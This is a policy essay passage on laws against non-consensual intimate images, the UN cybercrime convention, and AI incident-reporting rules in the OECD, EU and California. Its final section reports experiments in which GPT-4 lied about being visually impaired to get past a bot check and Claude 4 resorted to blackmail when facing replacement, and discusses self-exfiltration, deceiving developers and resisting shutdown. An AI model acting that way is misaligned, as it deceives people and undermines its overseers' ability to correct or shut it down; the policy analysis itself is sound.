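*Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014) describes a woman, called Jane, who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised that only he would see the pictures. After they broke up, he posted one on a "revenge porn" site with her contact details, and strangers began to call her, many of them wanting sex. The police told her they could do nothing, because her state's harassment law required a repeated course of conduct and he had posted only once. He might have been prosecuted for publishing the picture if he had taken it secretly, but she had agreed to be photographed.

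Other offences failed for similar reasons. Hacking laws covered a stranger who stole pictures from a computer, but an ex-partner usually had them already. Fraud laws did not apply because he had not tricked anyone out of money. Laws against child abuse images did not protect adults. In *People v. Barber* (2014), a New York court dismissed a harassment charge against a man who had posted his ex-girlfriend's nude photos on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister. The charge required him to have contacted the victim, and he had not sent the photos to her.

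Prosecutors sometimes worked around the gap by charging something else the offender had done. In December 2013 they indicted Hunter Moore, who ran a site called Is Anyone Up, for conspiring to hack into women's accounts and steal their photos, but not for publishing the photos. California charged Kevin Bollaert, whose site displayed more than 10,000 people, with extortion and identity theft, because he allegedly ran a second site that took up to $350 to remove a picture. Neither hacking nor extortion charges would have worked against an owner who only published what users sent in.

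Weak enforcement added to the problems caused by the gap in the law. Hundreds of sites carried nude pictures of Holly Jacobs, and Florida prosecutors found that misdemeanour cyberstalking fitted the case. Investigators traced one post to her ex-boyfriend's internet address, but he said he had been hacked. The prosecutors decided that they could not justify a search warrant for a misdemeanour and dropped the case. Police officers had also told Jacobs that he owned the photos because she had given them to him. Citron and Franks attribute the lack of laws partly to a long habit of trivialising harms to women, and the same habit could hold back enforcement after a law had passed.

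### Copyright as a workaround

Most victims mainly wanted the pictures taken down. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, but no federal crime clearly covered the sharing itself. Copyright was therefore the claim that websites had some legal reason to answer.

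The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright in it. A victim who had taken her own picture could therefore send the site a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the site had to remove the picture promptly or lose its protection against a copyright claim. Jane could not do this because her boyfriend had taken the picture and owned the copyright. Some lawyers suggested that the person in the picture might count as a joint author, but no court had tested the idea. Two women who suffered the same harm could have different remedies, depending on who had taken the picture.

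Even a valid notice often failed. Revenge porn sites ignored many requests because they knew that most victims could not afford to sue, and a picture removed from one site could remain on others. Ordinary privacy suits were also of limited use. One judge awarded a woman $425,000 against an ex-boyfriend who had posted her photographs on 23 adult websites, but few defendants could pay that much, and victims generally had to sue under their own names.

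### "Revenge porn" and the intent to cause distress

People called the practice "cyber rape" and "involuntary porn" before "revenge porn" became the usual name. Franks (2013) preferred "non-consensual pornography", which also covers hidden recordings and recordings of sexual assaults, as well as pictures shared by an ex-partner. Campaigners such as the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2025) now use "image-based sexual abuse". American lawyers tend to use "nonconsensual intimate images", or NCII, as in Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The newer names describe the victim's lack of consent instead of the perpetrator's motive. A law built around revenge does not cover people who share images for other reasons.

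In England and Wales, section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* initially made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the person's consent and with the intention of causing them distress. A court could not find this intention merely because distress was the natural and probable result. A man who uploaded his ex-girlfriend's pictures to a website that paid for them could therefore argue that he did it for the money.

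The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) described gaps in the section. People who shared pictures for money, as a joke or for no reason committed no offence under it. Nor did people who altered an ordinary photograph to look sexual and shared it, even if they wanted to cause distress. By then, software that makes clothed people look naked in photographs was widely used, and one website offering it received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021.

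Parliament dealt with some gaps one at a time, usually after a victim had campaigned. Gina Martin learned that a man who photographed up her skirt at a festival had not committed voyeurism, because a festival is not a place where people expect privacy. Parliament then made upskirting an offence, but the new law did not cover photographs taken down a blouse. In 2021 Parliament extended section 33 to threats to disclose an image. The government said it had kept as close as possible to the existing wording while the Law Commission finished its review. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the image existed, but they still had to prove an intent to cause distress.

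The Law Commission recommended a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, with heavier penalties for people who acted to humiliate or for sexual gratification. The Online Safety Act 2023 largely followed this for sharing, with effect from 31 January 2024, and it also covers altered images. A 2025 Act made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, even if nobody shares it. That offence came into force early in 2026.

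The intent requirement was also disputed in the United States, where the objection to a broad offence was based on free speech. Bennett & Bennett (2015), a defence lawyer's blog, quotes Citron arguing in 2014 for narrow statutes that would punish only people who act knowingly and maliciously, and notes that Franks disagreed. The UN convention of 2024 leaves the intent requirement to each state.

### Reports and charges in England and Wales

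No figures exist for the years before 2015, because police and prosecutors dealt with the conduct, if at all, as harassment or malicious communications. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brought 206 prosecutions under the new section 33 offence in its first year and 465 in its second. Some of those defendants would probably have faced a harassment charge under the old law, and nobody has counted how many. But section 33 covered a single post, which harassment law often did not, so a good part of the increase probably came from cases the old law would not have reached.

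The growth did not last. The Law Commission gives magistrates' court figures for section 33, which are not directly comparable with the prosecutors' figures.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants proceeded against | 294 | 224 | 189 | 167 | 221 |
| Convicted in magistrates' courts | 225 | 157 | 139 | 125 | 162 |

The pandemic may explain the low figure for 2020, but the decline had started earlier. Reports to a national helpline for victims rose by 300 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while the number of defendants was almost the same in 2021 as in 2018. Victims may have become more willing to call, so the harm itself may not have quadrupled, but prosecutions clearly did not rise with calls for help. Between April 2015 and December 2021, 34 police forces received at least 28,201 reports of the offence, and 6.2 per cent led to a charge or a court summons.

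If the need to prove intent had been the main obstacle, charges should have risen after the law changed in January 2024, but the best evidence suggests they did not. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, asked every police force in England and Wales for its figures, and Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* analyses the 25 forces that gave full answers. They recorded 4,058 offences in the year to June 2022 and 5,151 in the year to June 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the final year, the first full one under the new law. Charges went from 236 to 233 between the same two years, so the share of offences that led to a charge fell from 5.8 to 4.5 per cent. The other 32 months of Refuge's data average about 18 charges a month, slightly fewer than in either of those years, so a late surge is unlikely.

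Dropping the intent requirement therefore seems to have widened the offence without increasing the number of people charged. Refuge's figures on failed cases suggest why. Police identified a suspect but charged nobody in 12,265 of the 21,905 offences recorded between July 2021 and February 2026. In 6,848 of these the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation, and in the other 5,417 the evidence was insufficient. Some of those 5,417 cases may have lacked evidence of motive, but Refuge's caseworkers mostly describe officers who were slow to seize the suspect's phone or took the victim's phone instead.

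Differences between police forces point to the same conclusion. The same law applied to all 25 forces, but Cheshire brought charges in 10.4 per cent of cases, Greater Manchester in 3.6 per cent, and Devon and Cornwall in 3 per cent. Even after threatening to share intimate images became a crime, some officers told women that the police could act only once the images had been shared. Refuge's specialist team has not yet supported anyone whose abuser was convicted of making such a threat.

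The new law may have had effects that these figures don't show. Charges might have fallen without it, and Jones does not separate defendants who could have been charged only under the wider offence. Refuge also campaigns for better policing, although its figures come from the forces themselves. The rise in recorded offences is harder still to interpret. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Sexual offences prevalence and trends, England and Wales* (2025) that recorded sexual offences rose by 11 per cent in the year to March 2025. Two new offences, sharing or threatening to share intimate images and sending someone a picture of genitals, accounted for over half of the rise. The ONS warned that the increase may reflect the new offences rather than more crime.

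Part of the change comes from how police record offences. Cleveland Police stopped using the old "revenge porn" code when the new offence came into force, and police did not have to record threats until the same date. Recorded threats rose by 344 per cent in three years among the 11 forces that could count them, but an unknown part of that rise reflects better record-keeping.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

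American states acted quickly once the harm became well known. According to *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (Franks, 2016), three states had a relevant criminal law before 2013, although Franks had earlier considered only New Jersey's to be clear. By July 2017, thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C. had such a law, and Google, Facebook and Twitter had banned the material. The states do not publish a joint count of charges, so there is no American equivalent of the English figures.

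State laws could punish the person who posted a picture, but section 230 still protected most sites. Congress changed this with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cover knowingly publishing real or synthetic images. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The Act therefore covers someone who posts a picture for money and causes harm, while section 33 did not.

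The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reported that he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had harassed numerous victims with real and AI-generated images and threats of violence. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. But he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were crimes before the Act. The maximum for publishing a fake image of an adult is two years, so most of his sentence probably rests on the older offences. A better test of the Act would be a defendant like Jane's ex-boyfriend, who posted a single picture. Mondaq reports a second criminal case and the seizure of two web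 domains that published faked images.

The part that applies to websites may matter more. Since 19 May 2026, sites that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty resembles the one created by a copyright notice, but the right to complain belongs to the person in the picture, regardless of who took it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces the rule, so victims do not need to sue. Orrick gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

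The FTC (2026) opened a complaint website when the takedown duty began, and JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen services that digitally undress people. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked the public to report sites that missed the deadline. Revenge porn sites used to ignore copyright notices because they did not expect anyone to sue, and they will probably ignore the new removal requests too unless the FTC starts to collect penalties.

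## The United Nations convention and cross-border gaps, 2017 to 2026

Laws against hacking and image abuse work best when the offender, the victim and the evidence are in the same country. The Budapest Convention was supposed to deal with other cases, but it binds only the states that join. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia is not listed in the Council's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

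The case of Alexsey Belan, a Russian hacker, shows how a haven can work. According to the US Justice Department, a European country arrested him in June 2013 at American request, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited. In a 2017 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had ignored an international notice for his arrest and used him to break into Yahoo, in a breach that exposed at least 500 million accounts. The officers' unit was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime. Russia had made hacking a crime in the 1990s, so its law did not prevent a prosecution, but on the American account its officials preferred to employ him.

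A more ordinary problem is that getting evidence from abroad is slow. Police usually ask their own justice ministry, which asks the foreign one, which then needs a court order under its own law. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. That December, American drug investigators wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. To avoid the slow procedure, they served a warrant on Microsoft in the United States instead of asking Ireland for help under the treaty between the two countries. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, and the dispute lasted more than four years, ending in 2018 when Congress extended such warrants to data stored abroad.

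Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, and Article 61 of Russia's constitution forbids it. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, who lived in Russia, over GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers. The FBI blamed the network for losses of more than $100 million. The next year the State Department offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but the reward was likely to help only if he left Russia.

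### Russia's proposal and the negotiations

Russia did not want to join the Budapest Convention and had its own idea of what a treaty should cover. Just Security traces Russian proposals on "information security" from 2000 onwards and connects them to a doctrine, partly about controlling information, that President Putin approved that year. In 2017 Russia circulated a draft convention at the UN. A UN expert group in Vienna was already studying cybercrime, but its timetable ran to 2021. Digital Watch's *Russia sumbits draft cybercrime convention to the UNGA* reports that frustrated supporters of a new treaty turned to the General Assembly, where Russia started a process in 2018 for the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

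In December 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to write a convention. Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime* gives the vote as 79 to 60. Many states that had opposed the project took part in the drafting, which began in 2022. The session planned as the last, in early 2024, ended without agreement, and 155 states met again in New York from 29 July to 9 August.

On 8 August Iran objected to several provisions and asked for votes on deleting them. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the results.

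| What Iran wanted to delete | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause that the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| "Without right" in the offence on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| The option to narrow which child abuse material is covered | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| "Without right" in the offence on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
| A paragraph on intimate images of people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 |
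| The safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| The non-discrimination clause on legal assistance | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia sided with Iran throughout. India was among the 23 states that voted to delete the human rights clause. Iran lost all seven votes and did not force a vote on the whole text, which the committee approved that day. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 24 December 2024.

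### Eleven offences

The United Nations convention requires each party to criminalize eleven kinds of conduct. Its full text appears in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). The Council of Europe's *Conventions on cybercrime* (2024), a briefing note on the final draft, calls the first eight offences "more or less identical" to eight of the nine in the Budapest Convention.

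| Offence | UN article | Budapest article | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | 7 | 2 | None of substance |
| Illegal interception | 8 | 3 | None of substance |
| Interference with data | 9 | 4 | None of substance |
| Interference with a system | 10 | 5 | None of substance |
| Misuse of devices | 11 | 6 | None of substance |
| Forgery | 12 | 7 | None of substance |
| Theft or fraud | 13 | 8 | Also covers deceiving a person through a computer |
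| Child sexual abuse material | 14 | 9 | Also covers accessing and financing it |
| Grooming a child | 15 | None | New |
| Sharing intimate images without consent | 16 | None | New |
| Laundering the proceeds | 17 | None | New |
| Copyright infringement | None | 10 | Left out |

The addition to the fraud article matters because the Budapest version covers manipulating data or a system, which does not fit well with scams in which the victim willingly sends the money. The UN text also covers lies told through a computer that cause someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, and so to lose property, if the liar wanted a dishonest gain.

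Grooming means communicating with a child, or making arrangements, through a computer in order to commit a sexual offence against the child. Abuse does not have to follow, although a state may require some further step towards it. A note that the committee attached to the treaty limits the laundering offence to proceeds of the other ten offences, so a state does not have to create a new crime for someone who moves drug money through cryptocurrency.

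Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) describes the convention as the first treaty to make it an offence to share intimate images without consent. Its drafters seem to have had in mind ex-partners who post real photographs. Article 16 defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" of an adult that was private at the time of recording. A software-generated picture doesn't record a private moment, so the article probably doesn't require states to punish sexual deepfakes, although they remain free to. English law had covered altered images for almost eleven months when the General Assembly adopted the treaty.

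The convention leaves out the offences that Russia wanted most. In a statement to the final session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft omitted crimes it had proposed throughout the talks, above all terrorist and extremist ones. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* adds that Russia also requested subversion and "discrediting the authorities". Even Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), which calls the convention a Trojan horse for repression, accepts that democratic states removed problematic crimes from it. As with racist propaganda in the Budapest talks, whether an offence went into the treaty depended mainly on which governments would accept it, and only slightly on how much harm the conduct did.

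### Evidence for any "serious crime"

The list of offences limits what states must punish, but it has much less effect on what they can help each other investigate. Article 40 requires parties to give one another legal assistance with the eleven offences and with collecting electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which Article 2 defines as conduct punishable by a maximum of at least four years in prison. The definition comes from the UN's 2000 convention on organised crime and depends only on the maximum sentence, so the crime need not involve a computer.

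Suppose a country punishes insulting its president with up to five years in prison, and a journalist there mocks the president in an email newsletter. The email company is abroad. Insulting a president is not one of the eleven offences, but the police can still ask for the journalist's emails under the convention because the maximum sentence is long enough. The state where the company is based can refuse because the act is not a crime there, but Article 40 also lets it choose to help anyway.

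A legislature can therefore bring almost any conduct within this part of the treaty by raising the maximum sentence to four years, without asking the other parties. The definition does not specify whose law sets the sentence, though presumably it is the requesting state's. Russia's defeat over the list also mattered less than it might seem, because terrorism and arms trafficking are punishable by more than four years in prison almost everywhere, so police can share electronic evidence about them even though neither is on the list.

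The Budapest Convention goes even further, because its parties cooperate over electronic evidence of any crime, however minor, as SIRIUS, a European project that helps investigators obtain such evidence, points out. On paper, then, the UN's threshold is a restriction. Critics are alarmed by who may use the UN convention, because any state can join it, while a state outside the Council of Europe normally needs an invitation to join the Budapest Convention.

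Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis* criticises the convention for reaching "any criminal offence". The criticism is correct for the powers that each state must give its own police, because Article 23 applies them to collecting electronic evidence of any crime. But cooperation between states is subject to the four-year threshold, and the power to intercept the content of messages as they are sent covers only serious offences that each state selects.

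The convention does less to speed up requests for evidence. It copies the Budapest Convention's contact points that answer at any hour and its procedure for preserving data while a formal request is on its way. It omits the faster tools in a newer protocol to the Budapest Convention, such as asking a service provider in another country directly for some kinds of data. Investigators can sometimes avoid asking another state, because Article 27 of the UN convention requires each party to let its authorities order anyone in its territory to hand over data they possess or control. According to SIRIUS, this applies even if the data is in another country, so it would probably have covered the emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. If a company offers its service in a country but has no presence there, the article covers only subscriber details, such as names and addresses. Police who want the messages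 themselves would still have to send a formal request to another state and wait for a reply.

### Extradition

Article 37 allows extradition only for listed offences that both states punish, except that a state may extradite for a listed offence that is not a crime at home if its own law allows it. The journalist's government could use the convention to request the emails, but not to request the journalist's extradition.

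A state may still refuse to hand over its own citizens. If it refuses only because of nationality, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks, as under the Budapest Convention. If this rule had bound Russia and the United States, Russian prosecutors would have had to consider the case against Bogachev, but not to charge him. In Belan's case, they would have been examining a man whom their own security service was using, according to the indictment.

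A party that thinks another has broken the convention's rules can eventually take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that Russia may have exposed itself to such cases by accepting this clause, but notes that Russia could opt out. All three states that have ratified so far have opted out.

### Intent and companies

All eleven offences in the convention require intention, as does helping someone commit one. Recklessness or negligence is not enough. A state that criminalises only what the convention requires will therefore have no offence to charge if a program breaks into a hospital's systems by itself, without anyone intending it.

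The intent required for a conviction will vary by country, because the convention leaves the description of the offences to national law. In Germany, intent generally includes foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. A German court might convict someone who released an AI agent while accepting that it could break into strangers' computers. An American court that took intention to mean a "conscious objective", as the Senate committee did in 1986, probably would not. The dual criminality requirement could then block extradition between the two countries.

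Article 18 requires parties to make companies and other organisations liable "for participation in the offences". The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. The wording is looser than in the Budapest Convention because it does not require that a director was involved, that someone failed to supervise or that the crime benefited the company. The Council of Europe therefore describes the threshold as lower. A firm whose junior employee hacks a rival could be liable even if its managers had supervised the employee properly.

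Like its Budapest counterpart, Article 18 applies only if the company participated in an offence, so it helps little in AI cases. A state could go further and attribute intention to the company as a whole, for instance by combining what different employees knew, but the article does not require this.

The serious-crime rule could matter more. A country could make it a crime, punishable by four years or more in prison, to let an AI system, through gross carelessness, break into other people's computers. It could then ask other parties for electronic evidence under the existing treaty, though they could decline if they had no such offence.

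### The critics and the supporters

Human rights groups objected mainly that the convention combines broad police powers with safeguards that depend on each country's own law. Article 24 requires protection for human rights and proportionality, but it calls for independent review and a right to a remedy only "as appropriate" and in line with domestic law. A state with weak courts can therefore meet much of the requirement without strengthening them. EFF warned before the final session that the draft risked criminalising protected speech. The list of offences in the final text does little to support that warning, though the serious-crime rule supports it more.

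Security researchers had a narrower complaint, published by CircleID (2024), that the January 2024 draft could expose them to prosecution for work that made systems safer. In the final text, the article on hacking tools excludes authorised testing, but the access offence has no exemption for good-faith research. States may limit the offence to people who get past security measures or act dishonestly, and Azerbaijan has done both. A researcher who finds and reports a security flaw in an Azerbaijani server should be safe from this offence if the court believes the motive was honest, but would not have that protection in a state that adopts the broad version.

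Technology companies hold most of the data that police want. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led the delegation of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, told Lawfare that governments could hardly expect much cooperation after adopting a treaty the private sector called "actively harmful". He described it as a secret system for getting access to data. Tennant said few technology companies came to the signing ceremony.

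Supporters reply that the alternative was worse. In a note on the convention, the Council of Europe, whose own Budapest Convention had the most to lose from a rival, called the result a narrow criminal justice treaty with the minimum safeguards that cooperation needs. It argued that without those safeguards the talks would have failed or produced a much narrower text. The new convention also gives Budapest parties a way to work with countries that cannot or will not join them. But the Council conceded in the same note that the fears of misuse "remain valid", and that it was unclear how anyone would ensure compliance.

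Both sides have a point about the safeguards. The convention lets a democracy refuse an abusive request for lack of dual criminality, or on grounds of discrimination or human rights. But more than 20 governments voted in August 2024 to remove some of these protections, and they will put up little resistance to requests from one another. Those governments could already help each other without a treaty, so the convention probably adds the most risk in states that are not repressive but routinely grant requests without asking what they are for.

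### Signatures, ratifications and the next protocol

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states and organisations signed over two days, by Tennant's count. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories by 4 December 2026. They include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's member states. The United States has not signed, and told The Record after the ceremony that it was still reviewing the text. Signing closes on 31 December 2026, though states can join later.

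A signature creates few obligations. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and only three have. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists their conditions in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. These conditions already narrow the list of offences the parties share. Qatar, which ratified in February 2026, does not consider itself bound by the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it regards them as contrary to Islamic law and its social values. Two of the convention's three additions to the Budapest list therefore do not apply there. Azerbaijan, which ratified in April, narrowed the access offence and requires serious harm for data interference. Viet Nam ratified two days later and will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same.

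A senior legislator told TASS in April that Russia expected to ratify the convention by the end of 2026, and Meduza reports that it will attach its own reservations. The convention would still need 36 more ratifications after Russia's to enter into force.

Governments have nevertheless started discussing more offences. The resolution that adopted the convention told the committee to negotiate a protocol on "additional criminal offences as appropriate", and the first session runs from 18 to 29 January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the early proposals. Russia has again asked to add extremism and terrorism, along with the criminal use of AI and a catch-all for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm through computers. China wants to punish people who deliberately spread false information with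 AI. It also proposes liability for firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services to criminals and "should have known" they were doing so. That would bring negligence into the UN scheme for the first time, but only for firms whose customers are committing crimes.

The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone drafts an offence, and Britain would ask whether the convention falls short and whether other treaties already cover the conduct. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention's wording is technology-neutral, so its offences already apply to a person who commits them with AI. According to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, the United States has questioned whether the negotiations should go ahead.

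## AI incident categories written before there was a case, 2023 to 2025

None of the eleven offences in the UN convention covers a program that breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to. While diplomats were finishing that treaty, other bodies were writing categories that could cover such an event. Nearly all of these categories define reportable events rather than crimes, so a company may have to report what its system did even if nobody there had a guilty state of mind. The hard part is the reporting threshold, which is how much harm or risk there must be before the company has to tell an authority.

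The drafters had few real events to work from. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators about to vote on an AI bill, took most of its examples of AI systems escaping control from experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that a freelance worker would help it past a puzzle meant to block bots. In a test by Anthropic, Claude 4 resorted to blackmail after learning that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about the size of the risk.

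### The OECD's incident and hazard

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. The broadest official one comes from the OECD, which in 2024 still called "AI incident" an emerging term. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

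- injury or harm to the health of a person or a group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. When a hospital's AI system recommends a lethal dose, the event is a hazard if a nurse notices in time and an incident if the nurse gives the dose and the patient dies.

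Neither definition sets a minimum size, and both cover misuse by people as well as systems that go wrong by themselves. A chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted song could therefore be in the same category as a fatal crash. The breadth places no burden on companies, because the OECD cannot require anyone to report. It uses the definition for a monitor that collects incidents from the news and for a common reporting framework that governments may adopt.

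Other voluntary collections are just as broad. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, includes events in which an AI system allegedly came close to causing harm. Sidhu and colleagues observe that regulations tend to define narrower categories. One reason is probably that a legal definition creates work and penalties for companies, which gives them a reason to dispute its wording.

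### Serious incidents in the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an incident or malfunction as serious if one of the following results from it, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
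- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's, with "serious" added to most items. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal also covered incidents that might have led, or might lead, to the listed harms, but the final text covers only those that do. Under this definition, the hospital's supplier doesn't have to report a lethal dose that the nurse catches in time.

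The Act uses the definition in two duties. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the national market surveillance authority within two days, a death within ten days, and other serious incidents within 15 days.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These companies must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible remedies, to the European Commission's AI Office. They must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

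The definition in Article 3(49) covers incidents involving an AI system, which in the Act usually means a finished product, while Article 55 regulates the models inside such products. It is therefore not obvious how the definition applies to an unreleased model that a developer is running on its own computers, and the Act's research exemption adds to the uncertainty.

### The EU's code of practice

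In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets some deadlines for the obligations in Article 55.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of the model's weights | 5 days |
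| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The code's class for cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant to autonomous misbehaviour, and it isn't in Article 3(49) of the Act. It covers the theft of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it. It also covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside computer. A company that has not signed the code could argue that a breach that harmed nobody is not a serious incident under the Act. Signatories have in effect given up that argument,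 but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

Elsewhere, the code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess and reduce. The others are harmful manipulation, offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down without causing a breach or injury, the developer would have to reconsider its risk assessment, but none of the four deadlines would clearly apply.

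### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was much broader than the European definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of these ways:

- a model autonomously behaves in a way that no user requested;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escape or leak by accident;
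- technical or administrative controls critically fail;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same threshold applied to harm caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would have committed a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

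The developer had to report an incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody had been hurt. The clause on autonomous behaviour was very broad by itself, because AI agents often do small things that nobody requested. Only the condition about critical harm would have kept a developer from having to report every unwanted file an agent created.

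Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He then appointed a working group led by three academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025.

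### How California narrowed SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put several of the group's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. It dropped most of the old bill's direct safety requirements and relied on companies publishing and reporting information. A California State Senate press release quoted the group's finding that evidence about loss of control had grown since its March 2025 draft report.

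Critical safety incidents are the reportable events in SB 53. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing describes a wider category than the one in the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

| Event | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
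| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
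| A model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable under an amendment the author accepted that month | Not reportable |

Most of the narrowing came in amendments dated 5 September, eight days before the Senate's final vote. The amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Reports would now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. The committee's September analysis attributes the amendments as a group to "opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry.

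Some changes made the law stricter for companies. In July the committee had lowered the threshold in the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The final law also requires any developer of a sufficiently large model to report incidents, whatever its revenue, although only developers with revenues above $500 million can be fined for not reporting.

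The industry's objections were partly about evidence. Chamber of Progress, a trade association, argued in July that the idea of a model evading human control was too abstract, and that companies could be investigated for what a model might do instead of "what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also thought a $1 million fine was too high for what could be a paperwork error, and they repeated Newsom's point that a small company could build a dangerous model.

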